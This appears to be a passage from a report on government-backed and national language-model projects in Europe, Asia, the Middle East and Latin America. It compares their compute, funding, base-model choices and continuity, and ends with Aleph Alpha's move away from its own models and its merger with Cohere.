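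SOOFI had promised an open model with 100 billion parameters and a reasoning version. By the end of its funding, it had Soofi S, with 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026), the team took the design unchanged from a model by the American chip company Nvidia. Most of its layers use Mamba, a method that keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, so long documents take up much less memory. SOOFI pretrained the parameters itself on about 27 trillion tokens, so Soofi S still counts as trained from scratch.

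The training run took about 253,000 chip-hours between March and May 2026 at a Deutsche Telekom data centre in Munich. At an assumed price of four euros per chip-hour, that would cost about €1 million, a twentieth of the grant. A conventional model with 100 billion active parameters would have needed about 31 times as many hours to train on the same text and cost more than €30 million. A mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters in total could have cost a tenth of that, which the grant could have covered. Time was probably the tighter limit, since the funding ended only nine months after the launch.

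Soofi S performed well for its size. In the consortium's own tests, it beat every other fully open model in German and English, including Apertus. Outsiders then found rephrased questions from GPQA, the science exam, in the published training data. The team had selected only material labelled as practice questions, but GPQA's publishers had put that label on the test itself. SOOFI dropped GPQA from the comparison and recalculated the scores, and the ranking stayed the same. Flores-Herr pointed out that nobody could have found the error if the data had been secret.

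Publishing the model for general use took longer. The Decoder reported in July that the consortium was releasing the parameters but had not settled the licence. According to the project's site, Soofi, the project had not yet made a general release and was looking for companies to test the model. The consortium was still preparing the release on 7 September, according to *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026). On 19 October, the introduction to *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert comments, still described a SOOFI model as coming "soon".

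It is also unclear whether there will be a larger model. In July the team told The Decoder that Soofi L was already in training, but in September Ermisch wrote that the consortium would develop larger models if the project continued. Two experts disagree with the original goal. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, would rather see Germany work on efficient models and industrial uses than on ever larger language models. Björn Ommer of LMU Munich pointed out that leading language models take far more resources to train and run than other kinds of AI.

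### EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM

The EuroLLM consortium includes universities in Lisbon, Edinburgh, Paris and elsewhere, and uses EU research money and computing time on the EU's shared supercomputers. It released models with 1.7 billion and 9 billion parameters in 2024 and one with 22 billion at the end of 2025. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report, accompanied an improved 9-billion-parameter model, the web text used in pretraining, and the code. The team continued its work even though Unbabel, the Portuguese translation company among its founders, changed owners in 2025.

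The team had its next grant soon after the 22-billion-parameter model. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty* describes an allocation of 2 million chip-hours on Jupiter, a new supercomputer in Germany, starting in 2026. The team plans to extend the model to speech, images and video, which may not involve pretraining another language model from scratch.

OpenEuroLLM is larger and has been slower. It began in early 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million and 20 organisations, including research institutes, companies and supercomputing centres, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. Securing computing time took most of the first year. In December the consortium announced that it had more than 10 million chip-hours on four EU supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). Three months later its coordinator, Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, said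 that finding more computing for the final models remained a significant challenge.

OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (March 2026) lists what the members had done by then. They had written software that could run on several supercomputers, so that the project would not depend on one machine, and stored copies of the datasets at three of them. They had also made synthetic text for languages with little material on the web, and trained models with 2 billion parameters to find the best mix of languages. The project promised a model with 8 billion parameters "by next summer", followed by a larger one and new versions of Finland's Poro.

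The first official model, Prelude 9B, was released on 2 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026). If "next summer" meant the summer of 2026, it was about three months late. It has 9.1 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 chips of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. Its design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3, but the parameters are the consortium's own.

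Prelude only continues text, but the consortium promised that a version able to follow instructions would come within weeks. The data for the last phase of pretraining was also still to come. OpenEuroLLM's page for the model, *Prelude 9B*, calls it experimental and says that work on a 32-billion-parameter model is just starting. If the team again uses 10 trillion tokens, training that model will take about half as much computing as training Falcon-180B did in 2023.

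### Falcon's smaller models

TII has released Falcon models every year since 2023, but it has not published another as large as Falcon-180B. The Falcon-H1 models, released in May 2025, have at most 34 billion parameters. In January 2026 TII added Falcon-H1R, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1 Arabic, with up to 34 billion.

In TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026), its chief AI researcher, Hakim Hacid, says the institute chose to put efficiency ahead of scale to make advanced reasoning cheaper and easier to use. Falcon-H1R makes up for some of its small size by writing several attempts at a solution and using its own confidence scores to drop the weak ones early, which improves its accuracy and reduces the text it generates. Hacid describes the Arabic model as a response to user requests for better handling of dialects, long documents and mathematics.

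TII reports good results for both Falcon-H1R and Falcon-H1 Arabic. Falcon-H1R solved 88.1 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while a model twice its size from the software company ServiceNow solved 86.2 percent, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R*. Falcon-H1 Arabic scored 75.4 percent on a public ranking of Arabic models, ahead of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which were both already more than a year old.

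TII probably also chose smaller models because, by 2025, the number of chips that had trained Falcon-180B was no longer enough to train one of the world's largest open models. A small model that is the best of its size attracts more users than a large one that is clearly behind. This does not necessarily mean that TII cut its computing. Training a 34-billion-parameter model on about 19 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training Falcon-180B did, and Soofi S was trained on 27 trillion.

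### Jais and K2

Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, has worked on two families of models. It developed the first, Jais, with the Emirati technology company G42 and the American chip maker Cerebras. The first Jais model, for Arabic and English, came out in August 2023 with 13 billion parameters, and a 30-billion-parameter model followed later that year. In 2024 the partners released a family of 20 models, some pretrained from scratch and others adapted from Meta's Llama 2. In December 2025 they released Jais 2, a larger model with 70 billion parameters that they pretrained from scratch.

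The second family is K2, which is unrelated to the Kimi K2 models from the Chinese company Moonshot. MBZUAI and its partners pretrained a 65-billion-parameter K2 model in 2024. In September 2025 the university and G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Three months later MBZUAI published the 70-billion-parameter K2 V2 along with its training data and code, Middle East AI News reported. Developers who build on Qwen cannot publish its original training data, because Alibaba keeps it secret. K2 V2 had its own base, and in January 2026 MBZUAI built the next version of K2 Think on K2 V2.

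Both families used a foreign base model for some releases and later pretrained their own models again. The university kept its researchers and its access to large machines throughout, and K2 Think let it work on reasoning methods before its own larger base model was ready. A consortium that turns to a foreign model because its grant has ended cannot return to pretraining in the same way.

### LLM-jp and Apertus

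Japan's LLM-jp began much like BigScience, as an open group that anyone interested in language models could join. But a permanent research institute, the National Institute of Informatics, convened it in May 2023 and later set up a research centre for the work. The group released a model with 13 billion parameters that October and one with 172 billion in December 2024. It did its largest training run on rented cloud computers, with support from first one ministry and then another. LLM-jp had to look for computing money as a consortium does, but the institute could apply for more on its behalf.

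Apertus has the most complete institutional support of any public project in Europe. Switzerland's two federal universities, in Zurich and Lausanne, employ its leaders, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, runs the Alps machine used to train its models. CSCS has promised regular updates over the coming years and now runs Apertus 1.5 as a service for Swiss researchers. The team has also published Apertus Mini, a set of 16 smaller models for modest hardware. It made them partly by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and partly by storing the parameters with less precision.

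The Apertus project has pretrained only one generation of models from scratch so far. Martin Jaggi, one of its leaders, described version 1.5 as an improvement on the first release, not an entirely new model. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the roadmap puts Apertus 2.0 in 2027, that the project uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing for AI, and that people disagree about whether it should. According to SwissCommunity's *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking AI model*, one critic complained that the universities had spent 10 million francs on Apertus while tripling fees for foreign students.

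In a May 2026 talk, Schlag (2026) made the team's case for Switzerland training its own models, citing legal compliance, open science, control over where the model runs, freedom to choose research topics, and teaching the next generation. These reasons do not depend on leading the field, so a permanent host can use them to defend a model that is well behind, whereas a consortium usually has to show results by a certain date.

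### Which projects keep going

A permanent host, computing power of their own, and a defined user could explain why some projects release further models. The table covers the first two features and counts only models that a team or its direct successor pretrained from scratch.

| Project | Permanent host | Where the computing came from | Years of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | No | One grant on a state supercomputer | 2022 |
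| GPT-SW3 | Yes | Time on a shared machine | One family, by 2023 |
| OpenGPT-X, then SOOFI | No | Public supercomputer, then Deutsche Telekom | 2024, 2026 |
| EuroLLM | No | A series of EU grants | 2024, 2025 |
| OpenEuroLLM | No | EU allocation on four machines | 2026 |
| Falcon | Yes | Rented from Amazon for the 180B model | 2023, 2024, 2025 |
| Jais and K2 | Yes | Partners' machines, at least for Jais | 2023, 2024, 2025 |
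| LLM-jp | Yes | Rented with ministry grants | 2023, 2024 |
| Apertus | Yes | Alps, at the national centre | 2025 |

A permanent host seems to help, but not by much. Three of the five projects with a host have pretrained models in more than one year, compared with two of the four without one. GPT-SW3 stopped despite having a host, and EuroLLM continued without one. Apertus and OpenEuroLLM are too recent to be strong evidence either way.

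Owning the chips matters even less. Apertus, which has the strongest claim to a machine of its own, has produced only one generation so far. TII, the most regular developer in the table, trained its largest model on chips rented from Amazon. In the projects with repeated releases, someone had arranged the computing for the next model by the time the last one was finished, or soon afterwards. EuroLLM had its Jupiter grant, LLM-jp had support from a second ministry, and TII had its budget. BigScience and AI Sweden had nothing comparable. This explanation is partly circular, because teams that mean to continue are the ones that apply for more computing. Money also complicates the comparison, since Abu Dhabi can afford a permanent host, many chips and several model families at once.

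Having a defined user does not clearly lead to more pretraining. Arabic speakers gave TII a reason to train a special model, but a developer who knows exactly what a model is for can often adapt an existing one. In July 2026, for example, the European Commission's translation department released a model for EU institutions, trained on their multilingual texts. Slator (2026) reports that the department started from Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, even though the EU had paid for EuroLLM and was paying for OpenEuroLLM. Timing may explain the choice, since Mixtral appeared in December 2023, before either consortium had released a model.

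The consortia tend to define their users broadly. The EU expects OpenEuroLLM to serve European businesses, start-ups and innovators, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*. Apertus's clearest users, such as the canton of Ticino, emerged after its release. Swissinfo counts at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derived models. But it also reports that Liip, a Zurich digital agency that tested Apertus for answering residents' questions, has not yet used it in a client's project. Liip found version 1.5 better at following instructions but still too likely to go beyond its sources.

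### When a consortium ends on schedule

A consortium can end without having failed. BigScience set out to train a large multilingual model that researchers could study, and it did. Its data and code helped later projects, and its members took what they had learned to Mistral, Falcon and EuroLLM. OpenGPT-X trained people who went on to build a better model at SOOFI. If a government wants expertise and open research material, a project of two or three years can be a cheap way to get them, and a permanent laboratory may not be worth the cost.

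But the knowledge passes on only if somebody funds the next project in time, and consortia have not steadily scaled up from one project to the next. Soofi S and Prelude 9B took about 5.2 × 10²³ and 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2026, only about a third more than BLOOM in 2022, while the largest known training run grew about 200-fold. The newer models use compute much more efficiently, and Soofi S outscored Apertus, which took far more compute to train, in tests by Soofi S's developers. Still, each consortium has started again with a fairly small model and promised a larger one later, and the larger one has tended to arrive after the funding ended or not at all.

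Someone other than the original funder may also benefit. Hesslow and Launay gained expertise on a French public supercomputer, which helped a laboratory in Abu Dhabi when they worked on Falcon. Le Scao, Saulnier and Wang took theirs to a company in Paris. The BigScience consortium ended in 2022, and the independent developer that France gained a year later has lasted much longer.

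## Projects that moved to foreign open-weight models

AI Sweden and Singapore's SEA-LION project both switched from pretraining their own models to building on foreign ones, SEA-LION in 2024. Teams in Taiwan, Greece and Chile have built on foreign base models from the start. The main attraction is cost, because the company that released the base model has already paid for most of the training.

### How a team adapts a base model

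A team begins by downloading the base model's parameters and deciding what to do about its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can take as input or produce as output. Developers build this list from their own training text. If that text is mostly English, common English words get one token each, while a Tamil or Khmer word is split into many fragments. A page of Tamil then takes more computing and uses up more of the amount of text the model can process at once. The team can add Tamil words and syllables to the list. Each new token needs a row in two of the model's parameter tables, one that converts tokens to numbers at the input and one that scores candidates for the next token at the output. The new rows are untrained, so teams often start them with averages of the rows for the fragments they replace.

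Teams then continue pretraining the model, mostly on local text. The model can lose its English, mathematics and coding skills in the process, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Teams limit this by including material on those subjects in the training data. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen et al., 2025) describes trial runs of 10 billion tokens each, with different proportions of text. The team chose a mix of 55 percent Southeast Asian languages, 25 percent English and 20 percent computer code.

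To teach the model to answer questions, Ng and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 9.5 million pairs of instructions and answers, mostly in English and about mathematics, code and reasoning. They then used 7.3 million more, including 5 million that Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen had generated in Southeast Asian languages. Continued pretraining had weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, so the team also merged its parameters with those of the original Llama and other models based on it.

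### What adaptation costs

The November 2025 version of SEA-LION shows how large the saving can be. Alibaba had pretrained its base, Qwen3-32B, on 36 trillion tokens, and the adapted version read another 100 billion in Southeast Asian languages, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). All 32 billion parameters are active, so the rule of thumb gives:

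pretraining the base: 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

continued pretraining: 6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²² FLOP

Training the base model took 360 times as much compute as adapting it, and about as much as training Apertus. The adaptation took less than half the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model that Singapore had pretrained from scratch in 2023.

Germany's Soofi S, which took only its design from Nvidia, needed about 253,000 chip-hours of pretraining. In 2026 Singapore adapted an Nvidia model of almost the same size, but it started from Nvidia's trained parameters and trained them on another 150 billion tokens. This took 32 chips 114 hours, or about 3,700 chip-hours, according to the technical report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). At €4 per chip-hour, the training would cost about €15,000, compared with about €1 million for Soofi S. Neither figure includes staff,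 data collection or failed experiments, which probably cost an adapting team far more than the final run.

### SEA-LION, version by version

AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, develops SEA-LION. It pretrained the first two models on 256 rented Nvidia chips, taking 14 days for the 3-billion-parameter model and 26 days for the 7-billion-parameter one, according to Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained*. It also made its own vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, eight times the size of Llama 2's. Leslie Teo, who leads the programme's AI products, gave two reasons for not adapting Llama 2. The first was that only 0.5 percent of Llama 2's data came from Southeast Asia, compared with 13 percent of SEA-LION's. The second was that Meta had not disclosed its data sources, and AI Singapore wanted a model that people could use without worrying about copyright.

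In early tests, the 7-billion-parameter model came second to GPT-4 in reasoning and in translation from English to Indonesian, and beat it at recognising sentiment. Computer Weekly described the test suite, BHASA, as independent of the work on SEA-LION, but five of BHASA's six authors also co-wrote the paper by Ng and colleagues.

The second version, in 2024, started from Llama 3. Meta had not published that model's training data either, so the team gave up the copyright argument by switching. For version 3 the team adapted both Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, training each on 200 billion more tokens. This took about six days for Llama and ten for Gemma. Gemma did best on the team's multilingual tests, and its vocabulary suited the region's languages. In Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, William Tjhi, AI Singapore's head of artificial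 intelligence, credited the vocabulary with much of the improvement.

Ng and colleagues report large gains on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's set of tests in Southeast Asian languages. The average score rose from 41.5 to 61.8 for the Llama version and from 55.3 to 69.4 for the Gemma version. These averages probably overstate the improvement. The average printed for the unmodified Gemma is lower than nine of the ten individual scores beside it, and a plain average of the seven scores for language tasks and instruction following gives smaller gains of about 13 points for Llama and 6 for Gemma. The adapted models also did slightly better than the originals on English tests, so they had not lost much of their earlier ability.

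AI Singapore built version 4 of SEA-LION on several base models. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival Southeast Asian model, reports that it adapted Gemma 3 with about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages and Qwen3 with about 100 billion in seven. Alibaba Cloud, which gave technical support for the Qwen version, announced that this version ranked first on SEA-HELM among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. The team had not settled on one supplier, although TechNode presented the move as a switch from Meta to Alibaba. Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports that in early 2026 Mark Pereira, who runs the team's partnerships, described variants based on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Switzerland's Apertus.

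SEA-LION version 4.5, from May 2026, had no continued pretraining. The team trained Qwen3.6-27B to imitate a much larger Qwen model on Southeast Asian questions, then merged parameters, according to AI Singapore's model page, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. Montalan (2026), a team member, announced a smaller version based on Google's Gemma 4 at the same time.

Version 4.8, from September 2026, went back to continued pretraining, this time with two models from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family. The team then used a form of distillation in which the model being trained writes its own answers, and a stronger Nvidia model with 550 billion parameters identifies the token it rates most likely at each position. The smaller model learns from its own mistakes, which a fixed set of good answers might never cover.

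On SEA-HELM, the larger of the two models rose from 49.3 to 63.4. Its Burmese score rose from 5.0 to 31.4 and its Tamil score from 21.8 to 56.4. According to the abstract, the smaller model rose from 46.1 to 51.6, but 46.1 is the score of a newer Nvidia model. The model the team adapted scored 46.9 and was slightly better in Thai than the finished SEA-LION.

When the team switched to Nvidia's Nemotron, it kept the model's vocabulary so that the existing parameters would still fit. This vocabulary needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as SEA-LION's earlier one did, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* concludes that training on more local text cannot fully make up for this. The team had designed its own vocabulary for the region in 2023, and it had picked Gemma 2 partly because that model's vocabulary suited the region's languages.

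LLM Reference's model directory, *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, lists a version 5 from November 2026 with base models from Alibaba, Nvidia and Google, and none from Meta.

The table estimates how much pretraining AI Singapore did itself for the main versions with known token counts, using the same rule of thumb.

| Version | Year | Base model | Tokens added | Pretraining by the project, FLOP |
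|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, 7B | 2023 | None | 980 billion | 4.1 × 10²² |
| v3, 9B | 2024 | Gemma 2 | 200 billion | 1.1 × 10²² |
| v4, 27B | 2025 | Gemma 3 | 500 billion | 8.1 × 10²² |
| v4, 32B | 2025 | Qwen3 | 100 billion | 1.9 × 10²² |
| v4.5, 27B | 2026 | Qwen3.6 | None | None |
| v4.8, 30B | 2026 | Nemotron 3 | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ |
| v4.8, 120B | 2026 | Nemotron 3 | 33.5 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ |

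After moving to foreign bases, the team used about twice as much compute to adapt Gemma 3 as it had used for its own 7-billion-parameter model. Its pretraining compute fell only in 2026, when continued pretraining of each Nvidia model took about a thirtieth of the Gemma 3 figure. This was partly because just a tenth of the Nvidia models' parameters are active. Another reason is that the newer bases already handled Southeast Asian languages other than Burmese and Tamil fairly well, so fine-tuning and distillation were a better use of the team's time.

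### TAIDE, Meltemi, Krikri and Latam-GPT

Taiwan's TAIDE team began by training Llama 2 on additional Traditional Chinese text, then moved to Llama 3 and later to Gemma 3. The project was meant to avoid mainland Chinese influence, so an American base model suited it better than one from Alibaba, but the choice made Taiwan more dependent on American technology.

Greece's Institute for Language and Speech Processing released Meltemi, based on France's Mistral 7B, in 2024 and Krikri, based on Llama 3.1, in 2025. For both, the researchers added Greek tokens to the vocabulary, then continued pretraining on Greek and English text. A larger vocabulary is easier to justify for a model that targets one language than for one that targets several, as SEA-LION's recent versions do.

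Latam-GPT, led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, has the widest membership of these projects. Sixty institutions in 15 countries took part, according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*. Its stated aim at its launch in early 2026 was to "develop capabilities in the region to have independence", according to International Intrigue's *Should all countries launch their own LLMs?* It also uses Llama, according to Consensus Drift. Meta did the original pretraining, so the independence the project offers is mostly in the text its members gathered and what they learned about training a large model.

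Adapted models can become the base for other models. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI builds on Singapore's SEA-LION, so a change in what Meta or Google releases could affect Sahabat-AI through SEA-LION.

### Which base models governments choose

As of June 2026, 14 of the 25 model projects in the CNAS index that disclose their base model use Llama. Models from Mistral, Google and Alibaba are the next most common. Llama's count was also 14 in January, when 23 projects disclosed a base model, so its lead comes from older projects. The number of projects using Mistral's models stopped growing earlier. Six used them by the end of 2025, and the most recent, Poland's PLLuM, dates from February 2025.

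Few national projects used Chinese models before 2025, but CNAS found them in use in six countries by mid-2026. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Qwen, which was the base for the Emirati model K2 Think. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM had help from the Chinese company 01.AI and reportedly uses a proprietary Chinese base. SEA-LION is the only Qwen project that the index dates before 2025. It launched in 2023 but did not release a Qwen-based model until November 2025. Three-fifths of the foreign bases were still American.

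The number of projects that train models from scratch, instead of building on foreign ones, more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026, which CNAS attributes to fear of being cut off by foreign suppliers. Recent examples include Spain's ALIA and Malaysia's ILMU, which the conglomerate YTL built with Universiti Malaya. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and all are far behind the leading models, but some are useful. For example, Ticino's fine-tuned version of Apertus translated the canton's documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

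The growth comes mainly from new projects, and few teams have gone back to pretraining after adapting a foreign model. MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi is the clearest exception.

### What happens if the releases stop

Teams that adapt foreign open-weight models depend on other organisations continuing to publish strong ones, and Meta and Alibaba, which make Llama and Qwen, have become less dependable. In 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that the company's new model, Muse Spark, "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Before Meta added safeguards, the model had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities. Consensus Drift, which reported Wang's remark, also found that Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach to Qwen.

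Neither signal is a promise to stop publishing models. Wang was talking about one model, and "in its current form" leaves room for a later or weaker version. Alibaba has also continued to publish some models. SEA-LION 4.5 used Qwen3.6-27B, which was openly available in May 2026, and learned from a published Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Companies seem likely to keep their best models private and release smaller ones, which would still give national projects something to adapt but leave them further behind the frontier.

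Other suppliers have partly filled the gap. Google has continued to release Gemma models. Nvidia publishes Nemotron and has a commercial reason to continue, since every organisation that trains or runs an open model needs chips. Projects that train models from scratch also add to the supply, and Singapore has used one of these models, Apertus. But Apertus is a much weaker base than the best commercial models, so a national team that had to rely on it would lose most of the advantage of adapting an existing model.

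If new open-weight releases stopped, a project could still run the parameters it had downloaded on its own machines, where no foreign company could switch them off. It would also keep its local data, tests and trained staff. Singapore could continue improving an old base model with better questions and answers, or fine-tune it for hospitals and courts. But it could not add much general ability, so the model would fall further behind the frontier each year.

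New licence terms normally apply to new releases, so a company cannot easily change the conditions for a model it has already published. But those conditions carry over to models adapted from it. AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v3.5-8B-R* comes under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, which requires the names of derived models to begin with "Llama". The Qwen-based version 4.5 has the much looser MIT licence. According to Fulcrum's analysis, the main advantage of training from scratch, as Malaysia did, is protection from changes in such terms.

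### Is an adapting project still an independent developer?

A project that adapts a foreign open-weight model does not count as a national language model project under the definition used here, because it does not pretrain its own model from scratch. There is a reasonable case for a broader definition, since CNAS finds that most governments care less about building a model on their own than about being able to run, change and govern it at home. A team like Singapore's decides which languages and text to train the model on, how the model should handle sensitive subjects and who may have it. Singapore's team has also trained separate safety filters for the region, because models whose safety training was mostly in English often miss harmful requests in other languages.

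SEA-LION's record also supports this view. Since 2024 the team has used models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, Nvidia and the Swiss universities, so no single supplier could have ended the project. A small developer that pretrains its own model with chips and cloud services from American companies may be easier to stop. The team also did more pretraining for Gemma 3 in 2025 than for its original model in 2023, so it would be strange to call the later work mere customisation if the earlier work counts as development.

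The argument against adapting a foreign model is that the national team doesn't control many of the basic choices. The base model's developer chose the size, the design, most of the training data and, in Nvidia's case, a vocabulary that handles Khmer and Tamil badly. Most of the adapted model's ability in mathematics, coding and reasoning comes from the base. Adaptation can greatly improve a model in a language it handles poorly, as it did for Burmese and Tamil, but it has not made a model much more capable overall than its base. Governments disagree about how much borrowing is acceptable. South Korea disqualified Naver from its sovereign AI programme over borrowed components, while Singapore has funded adaptation for years. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, said in November 2025 that SEA-LION was "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards" (*Opening Remarks by SMS Tan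 Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*).

The narrower definition is the right one for counting organisations that could train near-frontier models, because those models need far more compute than small ones. Singapore could afford to pretrain a small model again, since a run like the one for Soofi S would cost about €1 million and the country set aside S$70 million (about $52 million) for its national language models. A near-frontier run, at a tenth of Grok 4's compute, would need 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would take about 24 million chip-hours at the rate Soofi S achieved and cost nearly €100 million, about twice the programme's budget.

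## Companies and programmes that stopped training their own models

Singapore's SEA-LION team gave up pretraining from scratch but still releases new models. Aleph Alpha, the German start-up behind the Luminous models, moved further from model-building. In September 2024 it stopped treating its own models as its main product and began selling software that could also run other companies' models. Two years later it signed an agreement to join Cohere, a larger AI company from Toronto, in a takeover that both companies call a merger.

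### Germany's national champion

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach started Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. In April 2022 they released Luminous, which could process images and text in five languages. OpenAI launched ChatGPT seven months later, and German politicians wanted a German counterpart. *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) reports that Andrulis was soon meeting Chancellor Olaf Scholz frequently and appearing in public with Robert Habeck, the economy minister. In November 2023 Habeck joined him to announce that Aleph Alpha, which had about 60 employees, had raised more than $500 million. The business newspaper Handelsblatt put Andrulis on its cover and wrote that all of Europe should hope for his success, though Ludwig Ensthaler, the company's first investor, wondered whether the cover was a joke.

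Only €110 million of the $500 million (about €465 million at the time) was equity, meaning money that investors paid for shares. The largest part, €300 million, was a ten-year research grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, set up by the billionaire behind the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. The remaining €55 million or so consisted of revenue guarantees from the investors. The company confirmed this breakdown only well after the announcement.

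The grant was about €30 million a year and tied the company's research to the Schwarz Group, the founder's retail conglomerate. Training a much larger model takes a lot of money at once, and the equity was the only part of the round that clearly provided it. A month later Mistral, in Paris, raised €385 million to build its own language models, three and a half times Aleph Alpha's equity.

Aleph Alpha forecast sales of €5.9 million for 2023 but took in a little under €1 million. It told investors to expect €20 million in 2024 and €70 million in 2025. By September 2024, it had about €20 million in annual recurring revenue, according to two unnamed people cited by Bergen. That measure extends current subscriptions over a full year, so a company can reach €20 million well before it has received that much. Andrulis said the company was on course to beat its 2024 target.

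Aleph Alpha had 30 to 40 customers, with public bodies prominent among them, and 90 to 95 percent of its business was in Germany. In July 2024 it announced that government employees in its home state, Baden-Württemberg, would soon use its system, and it later had contracts with the federal digital ministry.

### From models to an operating system

The new strategy centred on PhariaAI, which the company called an operating system for generative AI. It connects an organisation's files and office software to one or more language models, which the customer can choose from Aleph Alpha or its rivals. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen. He blamed the industry's concentration in a few companies and the cost of the computing race that followed.

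State employees in Baden-Württemberg use an AI system to manage files, search documents and write emails. In 2024 one part of it ran on Aleph Alpha's model and another on a model from Mistral.

Luminous received no notable updates after the 2023 funding round, and Aleph Alpha later marked it as deprecated, which tells customers not to rely on it. Dingemanse (2025), in the European Open Source AI Index, a database that grades how open models are, could find no working copy. Based on the missing documentation, he speculated that Luminous may never have been a functioning model of the company's own. Aleph Alpha had published a model by then, the 7-billion-parameter Pharia-1.

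Aleph Alpha stopped competing with OpenAI and Meta in 2024 but continued to train models on a much smaller scale. On 3 October 2026 it released Kolibri, an open-weight model for German and English with 78 billion parameters, of which about 3.5 billion are active. Kumar (2026), in *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*, reports that the company trained it from scratch on machines in Germany and Finland. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) describes it as a specialised model for public administration and industry. According to LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026), it is not the strongest open-weight reasoning model, and the reasons to choose it are its German, its compliance with European law and its efficiency once installed.

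Kolibri makes Aleph Alpha an independent developer again by the definition used here, but the model is far from the frontier. It has 3.5 billion active parameters, so by the rule of thumb its training took 2.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. To reach a tenth of Grok 4's training compute, Aleph Alpha would have had to train it on about 2,400 trillion tokens, nearly 90 times as many as were used in 2026 to train Soofi S, the German consortium's model.

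### The founder leaves

While the company changed its product, the Schwarz Group gained influence over it. The group held more than 20 percent of the shares and wanted to build a European rival to Amazon's cloud business. In the summer of 2025 Reto Spörri, who had run Lidl's online shop, joined Andrulis as joint chief executive. In October Andrulis gave up his post and became chairman of the advisory board. According to heise's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*, the press release contained no statement from him. The Schwarz Group continued to pay Spörri on top of his salary at Aleph Alpha.

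Aleph Alpha cut around 50 jobs early in 2026, and Andrulis told the Swiss newspaper NZZ, "I'm out." NZZ reported that the company had pushed him out. According to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*, he would not comment on the new management or the Schwarz Group's influence, and he soon announced another AI start-up, this time with the consulting firm Roland Berger.

### The sale to Cohere

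Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan in Berlin on 24 April 2026, with the digital ministers of Canada and Germany present. The two governments had already agreed in February to cooperate on AI security, computing and innovation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

Aleph Alpha's shareholders will receive one Cohere share for every nine of their own. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* puts the split at about 90 percent for Cohere's shareholders and 10 percent for Aleph Alpha's. Press reports valued the combined company at about $20 billion, which would make Aleph Alpha's share worth about $2 billion. That figure depends heavily on investors' hopes for the merged company. Cohere's last valuation before the deal, in September 2025, was about $7 billion. If 90 percent of the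 merged company is worth that much, the other 10 percent is worth a little under $0.8 billion.

Estimates of Aleph Alpha's value before the sale range from €2.7 billion after the 2023 funding round, according to The Next Web, to about half a billion in 2025, according to a Handelsblatt figure cited by heise. The share split fits the lower figure much better.

The Schwarz Group, a large owner of Aleph Alpha, is also providing €500 million in structured financing for Cohere's next funding round, which its technology division, Schwarz Digits, announced in *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). The group's cloud service, STACKIT, will host the combined company's systems. The Decoder reports that Aleph Alpha's contracts with the digital ministry and with Baden-Württemberg were a major attraction for Cohere. The German government plans to become an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose orders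 make a company's income more predictable, and to give sovereign AI priority in public procurement.

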